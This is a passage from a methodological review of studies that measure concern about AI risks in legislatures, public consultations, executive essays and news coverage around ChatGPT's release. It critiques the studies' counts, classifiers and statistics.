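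If everyone has an equal chance of selection, the corrected share is the model's share in the full corpus plus the difference between people's share and the model's share in the sample. In the published figures for the 27 countries, GPT-4o put 3.45% of all harms under existential risk. In the sample, it found 48 where people found 38, a difference of −10/1,060, or −0.94 percentage points. The corrected share is therefore 2.5%.

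| Category | Published share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 31.1% | 25.8% |
| AI governance | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Usability | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Existential | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Structure and power | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Usability and existential risks are almost the same size in the published results, but after correction usability is nearly twice as large. The structure and power category covers the concentration of AI in a few hands. Existential risks are more than three times its size before correction and about one and a half times its size after. Societal risks remain by far the largest category, so the correction most affects the order of the smaller ones.

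The corrected share for extinction is lower than the 3.6% in the hand-coded sample because that sample seems to have overrepresented extinction. GPT-4o found it in 4.5% of the sample but only 3.5% of the corpus. Although the machine labels are biased, using them reduces the margin of error to about 0.7 percentage points either way, from 1.1 with the hand-coded sample alone.

The researcher need not give every text an equal chance of being selected for reading, as long as every text has some chance and the researcher knows what it is. For a rare concern such as extinction, it makes sense to read, say, half of the articles that the model labels as extinction and one in a hundred of the rest. This gives a good estimate of the false alarms and still provides some information about the cases the model missed.

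Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 classification tasks. It had little bias, and its margins of error contained the true value about as often as they should. The researchers note that the method does not improve the classification of any single article and applies only to labels that serve as the outcome in a statistical analysis. It also requires a set of documents that is complete from the start, so a study could not use hand-coded articles from 2023 to correct its counts for 2026.

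Newer work looks at errors that a comparison with hand labels can miss. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) addresses errors that arise within the labelling process. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the correction when the human labels are also unreliable. Unreliable human labels are common in research on AI risk, where even the three LessWrong coders, with only two categories to choose from, disagreed about one post in five. If coders tend to label any article that mentions superintelligence as being about extinction, the standard correction will move the count in the direction of their error.

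## Hearings, speeches and government consultations

Hearing transcripts name the speaker of every statement, so a researcher can tell a senator who fears extinction from a witness who dismisses the idea. This is harder with newspaper articles, which mix the author's voice with those of the people quoted. Hearings also follow rules that make comparison easier. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions and answers from US congressional hearings, relies on the rules that give members of both parties turns to ask questions and require witnesses to respond.

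The disadvantage of hearings is that a committee chooses the subject and the witnesses. If it invites chip makers to discuss China, the transcript will mention chips and China often, even if the country is more worried about something else. How often a concern comes up in hearings therefore depends partly on whom committees invite.

### How often legislatures mention AI

The broadest counts come from the annual AI Index of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) searched the proceedings of legislatures in 75 countries and territories for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found it in 1,557 sessions in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21%. The 2024 total was more than nine times that of 2016.

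The Index counts each session once, however often the phrase occurs in it. Suppose a parliament holds 150 sessions a year. In one year, members mention AI in 60 sessions, an average of twice in each. The next year, they mention it in 90 sessions, an average of 20 times in each. The number of mentions has risen 15-fold, from 120 to 1,800, but the Index would show a rise of 50%. Its count for this parliament could never exceed 150 a year, however often members mentioned AI.

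The search also leaves out the abbreviation "AI", as the 2021 edition did. The omission matters less here than in a search for news articles, because somebody in a long sitting will probably say the full phrase at least once.

Spain had the most parliamentary sessions that mentioned AI in 2024, with 314, followed by Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. A parliament that publishes a separate record for every committee meeting has more sessions to count than one that publishes a single record for the day, so these figures don't show that Spanish politicians are the most interested in AI. They also don't measure discussion of risk, since a session about research grants counts as much as one about autonomous weapons.

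Mentions of AI in US congressional committee reports reached 136 in the 2023–24 Congress, 84% more than in the previous one, but that is still a small number for two years of reports.

Figures from different editions of the AI Index are not always comparable. The 2025 edition reports 27 AI-related laws in the United States between 2016 and 2024, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 25 between 2016 and 2025. The total is lower despite the longer period because the researchers changed their method, and they warn readers about the change. The 2026 edition also measures congressional attention differently, by counting the witnesses at hearings on AI.

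### Who gets invited

There were 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The researchers searched the titles and descriptions of hearings for terms such as "algorithm" and "automation", then kept only those in which AI was the central focus. According to the appendix by Stanford HAI, this gave 425 appearances by witnesses at 107 hearings. (The appendix gives the cut-off date as 30 January 2025, presumably a misprint for 2026, since 102 people can hardly have testified in the first month of 2025.)

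The mix of witnesses changed as well.

| Witnesses from | 2017–18 | 2023–24 | 2025 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 27% | 37% |
| Government | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| Universities | 26% | 25% | 15% |
| Elsewhere, including non-profits | 26% | 33% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses, but in its chart the mixed category is one percentage point higher, a difference of one person among about 100. The early figures are based on even fewer people. If there were 23 witnesses in 2017 and 2018, which would fit all four percentages, only three came from industry.

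A change in who testifies can look like a change in opinion. Suppose 60% of industry witnesses and 20% of all other witnesses bring up competition with China. If industry's share of witnesses rises from 13% to 37%, the share of all witnesses who bring it up rises from about 25% to 35%, even though the rate within each group hasn't changed. A researcher can remove this effect by calculating the rate for each group separately and then combining the groups in the same proportions for every year.

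The subjects of the hearings show which issues committees thought deserved a hearing. Hearings on general AI governance had 113 witnesses. Among narrower subjects, national security and defence had the most, with 74. In the House of Representatives, 49 witnesses spoke at hearings on national security, 36 on finance and economic policy, and 15 on education and the workforce. None of the 12 hearing subjects is extinction or loss of control.

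Job loss probably comes up at hearings more often than these figures indicate. A hearing on unemployment would not count if AI came up only in the questions, and a hearing on "general governance" can cover almost anything. At one such hearing, where Sam Altman testified on 16 May 2023, the harms discussed included job displacement, bias, election interference and violations of privacy and intellectual property, according to *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

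That hearing also shows how software can misread a transcript. Its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and called the effect on jobs his own biggest long-term nightmare. A dictionary would record a mention of extinction and a mention of jobs, and a semantic network would link the two, but neither would show that the senator was worried about unemployment.

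Public transcripts also omit some of the discussion. In 2023 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held a series of forums on AI behind closed doors. It also arranged briefings for senators, one of them classified. Its later policy roadmap says that AI was changing national security and "raising the threat of potential doomsday scenarios". If senators talked about weapons and catastrophe mostly in private, counts based on open hearings will understate how often they discussed these subjects.

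### Did the public lead Congress?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) used Twitter (now X) posts by members of Congress to test whether politicians follow the public's concerns about AI. The study covers 2017 to 2019 and identifies three ways of presenting AI, or frames, mainly with dictionaries. The "ethics" frame includes bias, inequality, human rights and safety. The "innovation" frame is about growth and productivity, and the "competition" frame is about losing an international race, above all to China. A text can belong to several frames or none.

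| Texts | Number | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets with the hashtag #AI | 4,895,518 | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Tweets about AI by members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| *New York Times* articles on AI | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

The newspaper appears far more concerned with ethics than anyone else, perhaps mostly because its articles are longer. If one word in 500 were on the ethics list in every source, a 30-word tweet would have a 6% chance of containing at least one such word, and a 1,000-word article would have an 86% chance. Comparing the two sets of tweets is fairer, but people who add #AI to their posts are unrepresentative of the public. Schiff suggests that this explains their preference for innovation.

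Over the three years, the ethics frame grew from almost none of the congressional tweets on AI to about half, and the competition frame grew from almost none to about a quarter. The early figures are based on very few tweets, but the direction is clear. Congress was already talking more about the harms of AI and the race with China before ChatGPT.

#### A lopsided result that proves little

Schiff then examined which groups led the others. The first test used ARIMA models, which predict weekly counts from earlier counts in the same series. For each pair of groups, Schiff checked whether an unusually busy week for one was also unusually busy for the other.

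A rise of one standard deviation (roughly, a typical departure from the average) in public tweets was associated with 1.49 more tweets from Congress, or 22% of its weekly average of 6.66. A similar rise in congressional tweets was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public. Schiff takes this difference as a sign that influence ran mainly from the public to Congress.

But the imbalance would appear even if both groups were just reacting to the same news. When counts from the same week are compared, the apparent effect of one series on another is roughly their correlation multiplied by how much the second normally fluctuates. Suppose the correlation is 0.25, and weekly counts typically vary by 6 for congressional tweets and 3,000 for public tweets. The apparent effect on Congress is 0.25 × 6, or 1.5 tweets, which is 23% of its small average. The apparent effect on the public is 0.25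 × 3,000, or 750 tweets, which is 2.4% of its average of about 31,000.

Schiff's significance tests fit this explanation. The p-value, which is the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if none existed, was 0.003 in one direction and 0.002 in the other. The p-values for the other pairs of groups were also similar in both directions.

The 22% increase is also uncertain because the weekly average doesn't match the total. An average of 6.66 tweets a week over three years would total about 1,040, but the table lists 1,477. Dividing 1,477 by the number of weeks gives an average of 9.4, which would make the increase 16%.

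A second test, vector autoregression, gives better evidence of who came first. It predicts each group's count from the counts of all three groups in the previous two weeks. Earlier public activity helped to predict congressional tweets and accounted for 9–10% of their variation, but earlier congressional tweets did not help to predict public activity. This suggests that Congress tended to follow users of #AI. It doesn't show that those users persuaded anyone, because hobbyists may react to news within hours while a congressional office takes a week to approve a tweet. Schiff also advises against reading the results as strict causation.

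When the public used the innovation frame, Congress used it 20% more. The increase was 13% for ethics, which was not statistically significant, and 4% for competition. Schiff concludes that the public had no special influence on politicians' attention to ethics. That may be right, but Congress posted only about two ethics tweets a week, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The competition result is more informative, because talk of China grew in Congress with hardly any sign that public tweets were driving it. Schiff suggests that politicians may have been listening to military and foreign policy experts instead.

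### What witnesses said after ChatGPT

The 2023 hearings gave researchers much more text. *Game changer* (Wang, 2024) combined a reading of that year's congressional testimony and AI manifestos with a semantic network. It found sharp divisions between several "pro-tech" groups, which emphasised innovation and economic benefits, and several "pro-rights" groups, which emphasised human rights and safety.

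This division explains much of the debate, but it cannot be used to rank extinction against other harms. It puts "safety" on the same side as civil rights, although people who fear biased hiring software may want quite different laws from people who fear a rogue superintelligence. Dario Amodei does not clearly belong on either side, because he runs the AI company Anthropic and has also warned senators about AI's dangers. Mixing manifestos with testimony further complicates the analysis, since committees choose their witnesses while anyone can publish a manifesto.

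In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the transcripts of six hearings that one Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the one with Altman. The six hearings contained 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. Leach marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes, without using software to classify the text. Three beliefs recurred among industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies serve American values, often in contrast to China.

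Both studies found that industry witnesses spoke mainly about innovation and benefits, but they differ on how much conflict there was. Wang, who was mapping the disagreements, describes sharply divided camps, while Leach, who was looking for common ground, describes assumptions that nearly everyone in the room shared. Both accounts can be true, because a senator and a company can disagree about licensing and still both assume that nobody can stop AI.

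#### What reading by hand adds

Close reading can track a claim from one speaker to another. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach noticed that Blumenthal's statement lacked Altman's qualification, a difference that a word count would miss.

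It can also find an argument that isn't tied to particular words. Altman never said that AI was inevitable. Leach infers that he believed it because he offered a choice between releasing AI gradually and building it in secret before releasing it all at once, with no option to stop. No dictionary of risk terms would detect this, and a language model would probably need instructions to look for it.

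But some of Leach's examples are weak evidence that senators took their ideas from industry. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, said at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle. Leach compares this with Senator Cory Booker's remark that there was no way to put the genie back. The phrase is a cliché, and Booker used it at the first hearing, months before Dally testified, so he couldn't have taken it from Dally's testimony. Senator Chris Coons also raised the contrast with Chinese values at the first hearing, while Leach's main example from industry comes from the fifth.

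The share of witnesses from industry is also unclear. Leach writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants", or 63%, but elsewhere gives the total as 21, which would make the share 48%. The ten apparently include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach's table labels as both academic and industry. Both are prominent critics of how companies are developing AI. Without them, industry's share of the 21 is 38%, close to its share in the Stanford figures for recent hearings.

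Leach's themes don't rank the risks, because the coding covered visions of progress and ideas that serve industry. The transcripts do contain fear of catastrophe. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who testified at the second hearing, had both signed the letter calling for a pause. Blumenthal answered that a pause was not going to happen and compared the boom to a gold rush. Russell also gave the largest estimate of the benefits, at least $14 quadrillion. A method that puts each speaker in one camp would miss either his concern about the risks or his view of the benefits.

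A committee can directly shape these results through its choice of hearing subjects. The subcommittee's fourth hearing was on journalism and its fifth on election deepfakes. Eight of the 21 witnesses appeared at those two hearings, so anyone who counted words across all six would find a great deal about copyright and political misuse. Another hearing on either subject would make it rank higher.

### Ten thousand letters to the White House

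Anyone may reply to a public consultation, without an invitation. In February 2025 the White House asked for comments to guide its AI Action Plan, and by late April it had published 10,068 of them. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify the full set.

The model labelled each comment with up to two of six "worldviews". Accelerationists want fast development and little regulation. National security hawks see AI as a strategic asset. Safety advocates worry about long-term and catastrophic risk. The other three labels are for supporters of responsible AI, open AI and AI in the public interest.

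| Group | Comments kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Big technology companies | 16 | 0.2% |
| Smaller technology companies and investors | 249 | 2.6% |
| "Civil society" | 9,318 | 97.2% |

Carvão and colleagues found that industry stressed American leadership, national security and innovation. OpenAI, Amazon and Meta leaned towards acceleration, while older suppliers such as IBM and Microsoft presented themselves as responsible. The companies largely did not advocate for safety, with Anthropic the notable exception. Civil society put more weight on trust, civil liberties, copyright and limiting harm.

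The account of the large companies is the most reliable part because the researchers read all 16 of their submissions. For civil society, they read 14 submissions from organisations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and PepsiCo, plus six from industry associations. The "civil society" category is unusually broad and covers private individuals, universities, governments, banks and every trade association, including those that represent technology companies.

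#### What the six labels leave out

None of the worldviews is about jobs. The model is prompted to choose "public interest" when a comment is about who benefits from AI and who is left out, so comments from a translator afraid of unemployment and a novelist angry about copyright would probably get the same label. No label covers people who reject AI altogether.

The model returned no valid second worldview for 463 comments from civil society, a larger group than the 265 technology companies and investors combined. Carvão and colleagues describe these comments as deeply sceptical. The main complaint was that AI companies had stolen creative work, but people also feared job losses and environmental damage, and some wanted AI development to stop.

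The model discarded another 485 comments as too vague, unserious or off-topic. One commenter wrote that AI "has no place in the future of America" and called it a scam. Another asked the government to bring data centres to Utah. Both comments give little detail but take a position. Discarding such comments probably removes more blunt opponents of AI than professional lobbyists, so any estimate of how many people oppose AI should include the discarded comments.

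The prompt may also inflate the number of national security hawks, because it applies that label to any comment that emphasises American leadership in international competition. The consultation followed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so people who wanted to be heard had a reason to use the government's language. Separately, the prompt lists "containment" as a typical phrase of both safety advocates and hawks.

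To test the method, the researchers compared Gemini with GPT-4 Turbo. The two models assigned the same group about 99% of the time and the same worldview 85% of the time, apparently before the final changes to the prompt. If the same rate held for the whole collection, switching models would change the worldview assigned to about 1,400 comments. That would matter a lot if the gap between groups were small, but little if it were large. The comparison doesn't show whether either model would match a careful human reader, and the researchers report correcting only a few errors by hand.

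People decided for themselves whether to respond, so the responses are not a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", as Carvão and colleagues call them. Artists who believed that AI companies had taken their work had a strong reason to write, while people with mild views had almost none. The collection is good evidence of what motivated people asked for, but it can't show how many Americans agree with them.

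### Fourteen texts by executives

Company leaders also set out their views outside hearings, in essays and manifestos. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The "doctrine" is excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems.

Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences as supporting or opposing this belief and calculated two scores. The first is the amount of supporting material minus the amount of opposing material. The second is the smaller amount as a percentage of the larger, to separate one-sided texts from those with material on both sides. In a simplified example, a text with 30 supporting sentences and 10 opposing ones scores 20 on the first and 33% on the second. A text with 20 supporting sentences and no opposing ones also scores 20 on the first, but 0% on the second.

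The executives held a wide range of views. After ChatGPT's release, their texts became more polarised and generally expressed more trust in technology. The executives often acknowledged a risk to introduce a technological solution. An essay can therefore mention catastrophe repeatedly while arguing for building AI faster.

Fourteen texts over nine years are too few to establish a trend. For example, if seven came before ChatGPT and seven after, and all scored 10 on the first measure except a later manifesto that scored 80, one author would double the average from 10 to 20. An average can also rise because enthusiasts start publishing, even if nobody becomes more enthusiastic. Pérez-Urbina's comparisons of the same leader at different times avoid that problem, and the paper reports significant shifts in some of them. It sensibly presents the scores as rough guides for choosing what to read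 closely.

### Which concern leads, and for whom

Competition with China is arguably the main theme for the large technology companies. It recurs throughout their submissions to the White House, where even Anthropic combined its case for safety testing with a demand for stricter export controls. Companies have an interest in making this argument, because a race with China is a reason to give them money, electricity and few rules. They may be sincere, but this interest makes the frequency of the argument in political text a poor guide to how dangerous they think the race is.

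In Congress, competition and security were becoming more common topics in discussions of AI before ChatGPT, and they later became the leading specific subject of AI hearings. They are still not clearly ahead of all other topics, since ethics was more common than competition in members' tweets up to 2019, and hearings on governance in general had the most witnesses. The hearing figures also don't separate the wish to stay ahead from the fear of misuse by terrorists or hostile states, because "national security" can cover both.

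Individuals who write to the government seem to care more about jobs and copyright than companies that write to it do. This is a plausible guess, since the only evidence is one group of 463 angry comments. Extinction isn't the top concern of any of these groups as a whole. A few witnesses care a great deal about it, and the Senate's working group took it seriously enough to mention it, but nobody has shown that it takes up a large share of political text.

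The evidence for 2026 is more limited. The White House uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so a simple count of that term is almost useless. Terms related to data centres are also ambiguous. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a topic analysis of AI policy texts, found a topic with the top terms "infrastructure", "federal sites" and "data centers" and interpreted it as building on government land, but a speech against a new data centre could use most of the same words.

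The questions that members of Congress ask at hearings on AI in general may be the best evidence of how Congress ranks the four concerns. Witnesses cannot choose the questions, every member gets a turn, and the subject is broad enough for any of the four to come up. A researcher could record which harm each member's first question is about and weight all members equally, so that a chair who speaks more does not count for more.

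## Did ChatGPT make coverage more fearful? Studies of one event compared

Several teams measured news coverage around OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and reached different answers, which makes the release a useful test of their methods. On popular news websites, sentences about danger became twice as likely to present AI as the source. In five national newspapers, headlines became slightly less anxious. In Dutch coverage of ChatGPT, alarm did not grow during 2023. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team counted, and some comes from small samples.

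### Who warns whom about what

The result for websites comes from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund. They used semantic frames, which describe typical situations and the roles people and things play in them. Unlike Entman's news frames, semantic frames concern what happens within a single sentence. The Warning frame, for example, has roles for a speaker and a topic. FrameNet, a database of such frames, lists the words that evoke each one.

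The analysis had five steps:

1. Software picked out the 49,120 sentences that mention AI in the 5,846 articles.
2. A program trained on FrameNet found the words that evoke a frame and marked the phrases that fill its roles. It found 420,155 frames, between eight and nine per sentence.
3. The researchers chose 19 frames related to danger, such as Warning, Catastrophe, Weapon and Theft.
4. They compared how often each frame occurred in the six months before the launch and the six months after it.
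5. Two of them read 400 sentences with danger frames, half from each period, and recorded the part AI played.

One of their examples is the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The word "warning" evokes the frame, "artists" fills the role of speaker, and "against using AI-generated images" fills that of topic. Marking these roles lets a researcher tell artists who warn about AI from a car whose AI warns the driver about ice, whereas a dictionary method would record only that "warning" and "AI" occur together.

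Ryazanov and colleagues, however, counted danger frames whatever role AI played in them, so the icy road would count too. They left such cases to be separated by hand coding. The method also misses sentences that call AI "it" or "the technology". It doesn't distinguish sentences that give a warning from sentences that dismiss one, because both evoke the same frame.

### More warnings, but no more catastrophes

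| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Warning frames | 37 (0.08% of all frames) | 845 (0.23%) |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source, first coder | 35% | 64% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source, second coder | 31% | 67.5% |

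The paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but the average number of articles per month rose just over sixfold. The average article also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times, up from 8.8), so total mentions rose between eightfold and ninefold.

The rise in articles with a danger frame, from 37.7% to 44.8%, overstates the change in tone. After ChatGPT's launch, the average article contained about 19% more annotated frames, which gave it more chances to include one about danger. If the extra frames were as likely to be about danger as the others, this alone would raise the share to about 43% (1 − 0.623^1.19). But danger frames cluster in certain articles. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 40%, which would still account for about a third of the reported increase.

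The share of frames that concern danger doesn't depend on length in this way, and it rose by a quarter. The counts in the paper's appendix show that the whole increase came from the Warning frame and two frames evoked by words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe". Together, these three rose from 0.54% to 0.98% of all frames. The other 16 danger frames, which include Catastrophe, Killing, Attack and Weapon, stayed at about 1.2%. The Fear frame became somewhat more common, but chance could explain the difference. Journalists were reporting more warnings about AI without writing more about violence and disaster.

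Some of the extra warnings came with a general increase in quotation. Statement, the frame for someone saying something, rose from 2.5% to 3.5% of all frames. But warnings grew faster, from 3 Warning frames per 100 Statement frames before the launch to 6.5 after it. The paper's significance tests overstate the certainty of these changes because they treat every frame as independent, while a single article may use "warn" in its headline, introduction and text.

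The hand coding is the best evidence of a change. With 200 sentences from each period, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, far smaller than the increase both coders found. The coders agreed on more than 75% of the sentences. Before the launch, about two thirds of the danger sentences presented AI as neutral or helpful, for example as opposing the source of harm. The coding may be biased, because coders could tell which period a sentence came from if it named ChatGPT, and a coder who expects more fear may see more of it.

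Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to particular uses of AI, such as fraud and abuse. Chatbots also brought new worries, including cheating in exams and more convincing scam emails. Sentences about vague or unspecified threats roughly doubled as a share of the sample, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, stayed at about 1.9% of the total, with 15 before ChatGPT's launch and 100 after it. This share is only a rough measure of how often journalists discussed extinction, since they can write about the end of humanity without mentioning AGI. Still, it suggests that discussion of very advanced AI grew at about the same rate as AI coverage overall, while discussion of misuse grew faster.

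### An anxiety score for headlines

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, studied almost exactly the same twelve months. They collected 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. They define "AI anxiety" as the unease that coverage conveys when it presents AI as a kind of alien, autonomous and beyond human understanding. They measure this instead of positive and negative tone because they think wild hopes and wild fears both misrepresent the technology.

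Sanguinetti and Palomo gave each headline a score from 0 to 10, based on nine features. A headline scores higher if AI performs the action, if the verb normally describes a person, or if GPT-4o detects a danger in it. Talk of the future, uncertainty, questions, pronouns and easy wording also raise the score, while naming particular people and places lowers it. To combine the features, they used principal component analysis, which finds groups of features that tend to vary together and gives each headline a score for each group. They kept three groups and added up the scores.

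Some of these features have little to do with fear. An invented headline such as "Can ChatGPT plan your next holiday?" could well score as anxious because it is a question, addresses the reader, makes AI the actor and names no person or place. The features also don't reflect a single underlying quality very well. Their McDonald's omega, which measures this, was 0.587 even after Sanguinetti and Palomo dropped five features to improve it, while researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

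After ChatGPT's launch, the average score rose by 10.6%. It fell by 6.8% in the national papers and rose by 61.4% in the regional ones.

The regional figure is much less impressive than it looks because it starts from a small base. The paper's totals and growth rates imply that the five regional papers ran only about 100 AI headlines in the six months before the launch, 79 of them in *La Voz de Galicia*. The *San Francisco Chronicle* had ten, the *Münchner Merkur* five and the *Manchester Evening News* one.

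*La Voz* also had the lowest anxiety score of all ten papers, and its share of the regional headlines fell from about 77% to 32%. The regional average would therefore have risen even if no newspaper had changed its style. If *La Voz* always scored 2 and the others always scored 4, the average would rise 37%, from 2.45 to 3.35. The results show a sign of this, since the regional increase of 61% is larger than the increase at any of the four regional papers for which Sanguinetti and Palomo give a figure (16% to 59%). The remaining paper, *Ouest-France*, had fewer than ten headlines in either period.

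Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newspapers that suddenly took up AI lacked the expertise to cover it soberly. This is plausible, but the two American newspapers are evidence against it. The number of AI headlines grew 10.7-fold at both the *San Francisco Chronicle* and the *New York Times*, yet the anxiety score rose by half at the *Chronicle* and fell at the *Times*.

The national result is firmer, since it rests on about 170 headlines from before the launch and four of the five papers moved in the same direction. But their headlines did not necessarily become more cheerful. Sanguinetti and Palomo's sentiment analysis of all ten papers found that negative headlines became 59% more common and positive ones 26% less common, although positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones. This result is weak too, because sentiment tools are often inaccurate, as the tests on economic news showed.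 Still, the same headlines showed a small increase in fear by one measure and a large one by another.

### A Dutch search for a moral panic

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025), Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues asked whether ChatGPT set off a moral panic, a short burst of public hostility towards something people see as a far greater threat than it is. They analysed 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed the same Dutch adults several times over those months.

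They translated every sentence that mentions ChatGPT into English and used a language model to label each one's attitude to ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. They scored each article by subtracting its share of negative sentences from its share of positive ones. The scores showed no trend, though negative sentences became less common and neutral ones more common. The number of articles rose at first and then gradually declined.

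The collection begins a month after the launch, so it can show whether alarm grew during 2023, but not whether the launch itself raised it. It also measures attitudes only to ChatGPT, so a sentence about AI wiping out humanity would not count unless it mentioned the product.

The share of respondents in the survey who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% at the start of the year to 88% by the autumn. Those who had heard of it rated its likely effect on society on a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better).

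| | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

Dubèl and colleagues report a slight trend towards more positive views. Their model predicts each answer from the same person's previous one, so it uses the first set of answers only as a starting point. The trend therefore leaves out a fall in the spring, at about the time of the letter calling for a pause in AI training. The fall was small, about a fifth of the typical spread in people's answers, and by then the average also included people who had only just heard of ChatGPT. It is not a sign of panic, but it shows that a trend can depend on where the measurement starts.

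The study also tested whether the news changed people's minds. For each outlet a respondent used, the researchers multiplied the days per week they used it by its number of ChatGPT articles and the articles' average sentiment, then added up the products for each respondent. Someone who reads one paper five days a week (10 articles averaging −0.2) and another two days a week (20 articles averaging +0.1) gets 5 × 10 × (−0.2) + 2 × 20 × 0.1, or −6.

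People exposed to more articles were more likely to learn that ChatGPT existed. The model predicts that 54% of those with fairly high exposure would find out between one survey and the next, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. Exposure to negative articles had no detectable effect on opinions. The estimate is precise enough to make a large effect unlikely, but exposure was estimated from habits that people reported only once, and few readers see every article in their newspaper. Dubèl and colleagues also point out that they could not test whether the media fuel panics, because there was no panic to study.

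### Fear in opinion pieces and quality newspapers

The number of Swedish opinion pieces in the study by Bruinsma and colleagues rose sharply from January 2023. The increase was largest for pieces about short-term risks (31 in all) and more modest for those about long-term risks (11). The paper shows this only in a chart of cumulative totals. Lines on such a chart can never fall, and a steeper line means more articles, which is different from a larger share. The claim that the emphasis on short-term risk has grown since ChatGPT may well be right, but the paper gives no before-and-after percentages to support it. (It also says that most articles had no core argument about risk, although its own table shows that 42 of the 74 did.)

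The three coders divided the articles among themselves, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between them. This omission matters because they found it hard to draw a strict line between short-term and long-term risk.

A few people can shape a count like this. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and authors from universities and industry wrote two more together. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, and without those four, long-term risk would have appeared about a third less often in the Swedish debate. Computer scientists wrote none of the eight academic pieces, although they wrote 13 pieces about short-term risks. Politicians and campaign groups wrote no long-term pieces.

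The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics of the press often allege. The papers tended to present AI's impact as inevitable but its direction as uncertain, and all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Existential fear therefore appeared in the kind of newspaper where the anxiety score fell. The university's account gives no counts, so it doesn't show whether such comparisons became more common after the launch.

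In *Hallucinating a political future*, Yadlin and Marciano (2024) found narratives of political fear, including fear of the machine, in press coverage of ChatGPT from around the world. They read only articles from the dates in ChatGPT's first year when reporting peaked. Reporting probably peaked when there was dramatic news, so these articles suit a study of what the fears were about but would exaggerate how common they were.

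### Why the answers differ

| Study | Texts | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Sentences from 18 popular websites | Danger frames and AI's part in them | June 2022 to May 2023 | More fearful |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | Headlines from ten newspapers | Nine features of wording | June 2022 to May 2023 | Up overall, down in national papers |
| Dubèl and colleagues | Dutch articles about ChatGPT | Attitude to ChatGPT | January to October 2023 | No growing alarm |
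| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish opinion pieces | Core argument about risk | 2000 to October 2023 | More pieces, mostly on short-term risk |

The definition of fear probably matters most. Sanguinetti and Palomo treat humanlike descriptions of AI as a source of anxiety. Ryazanov and colleagues measured such language separately, and found that sentences giving AI a humanlike role fell from 3.2% to 2.3% of the total after the launch, while danger frames became more common. A researcher who used humanlike language as a sign of fear would therefore conclude that the websites had become calmer. Before the launch, more than a fifth of the sentences giving AI a humanlike role came from one cliché, in which an image generator shows what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. These stories aren't frightening, but their headlines would score higher for anxiety on Sanguinetti and Palomo's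 measure.

Coding an article's headline can also give a different result from coding its sentences. If a newspaper printed "What ChatGPT means for schools" above a text full of warnings about cheating, coders would find no danger frames in the headline but several in the text.

The studies have almost no outlets in common. The *Guardian* is the only one in both the website study and the headline study, and its anxiety score fell by 6.2%. Counting danger frames in the *Guardian*'s articles alone would be an easy way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the choice of outlets. Sanguinetti and Palomo have published their data, and Ryazanov and colleagues offer theirs on request.

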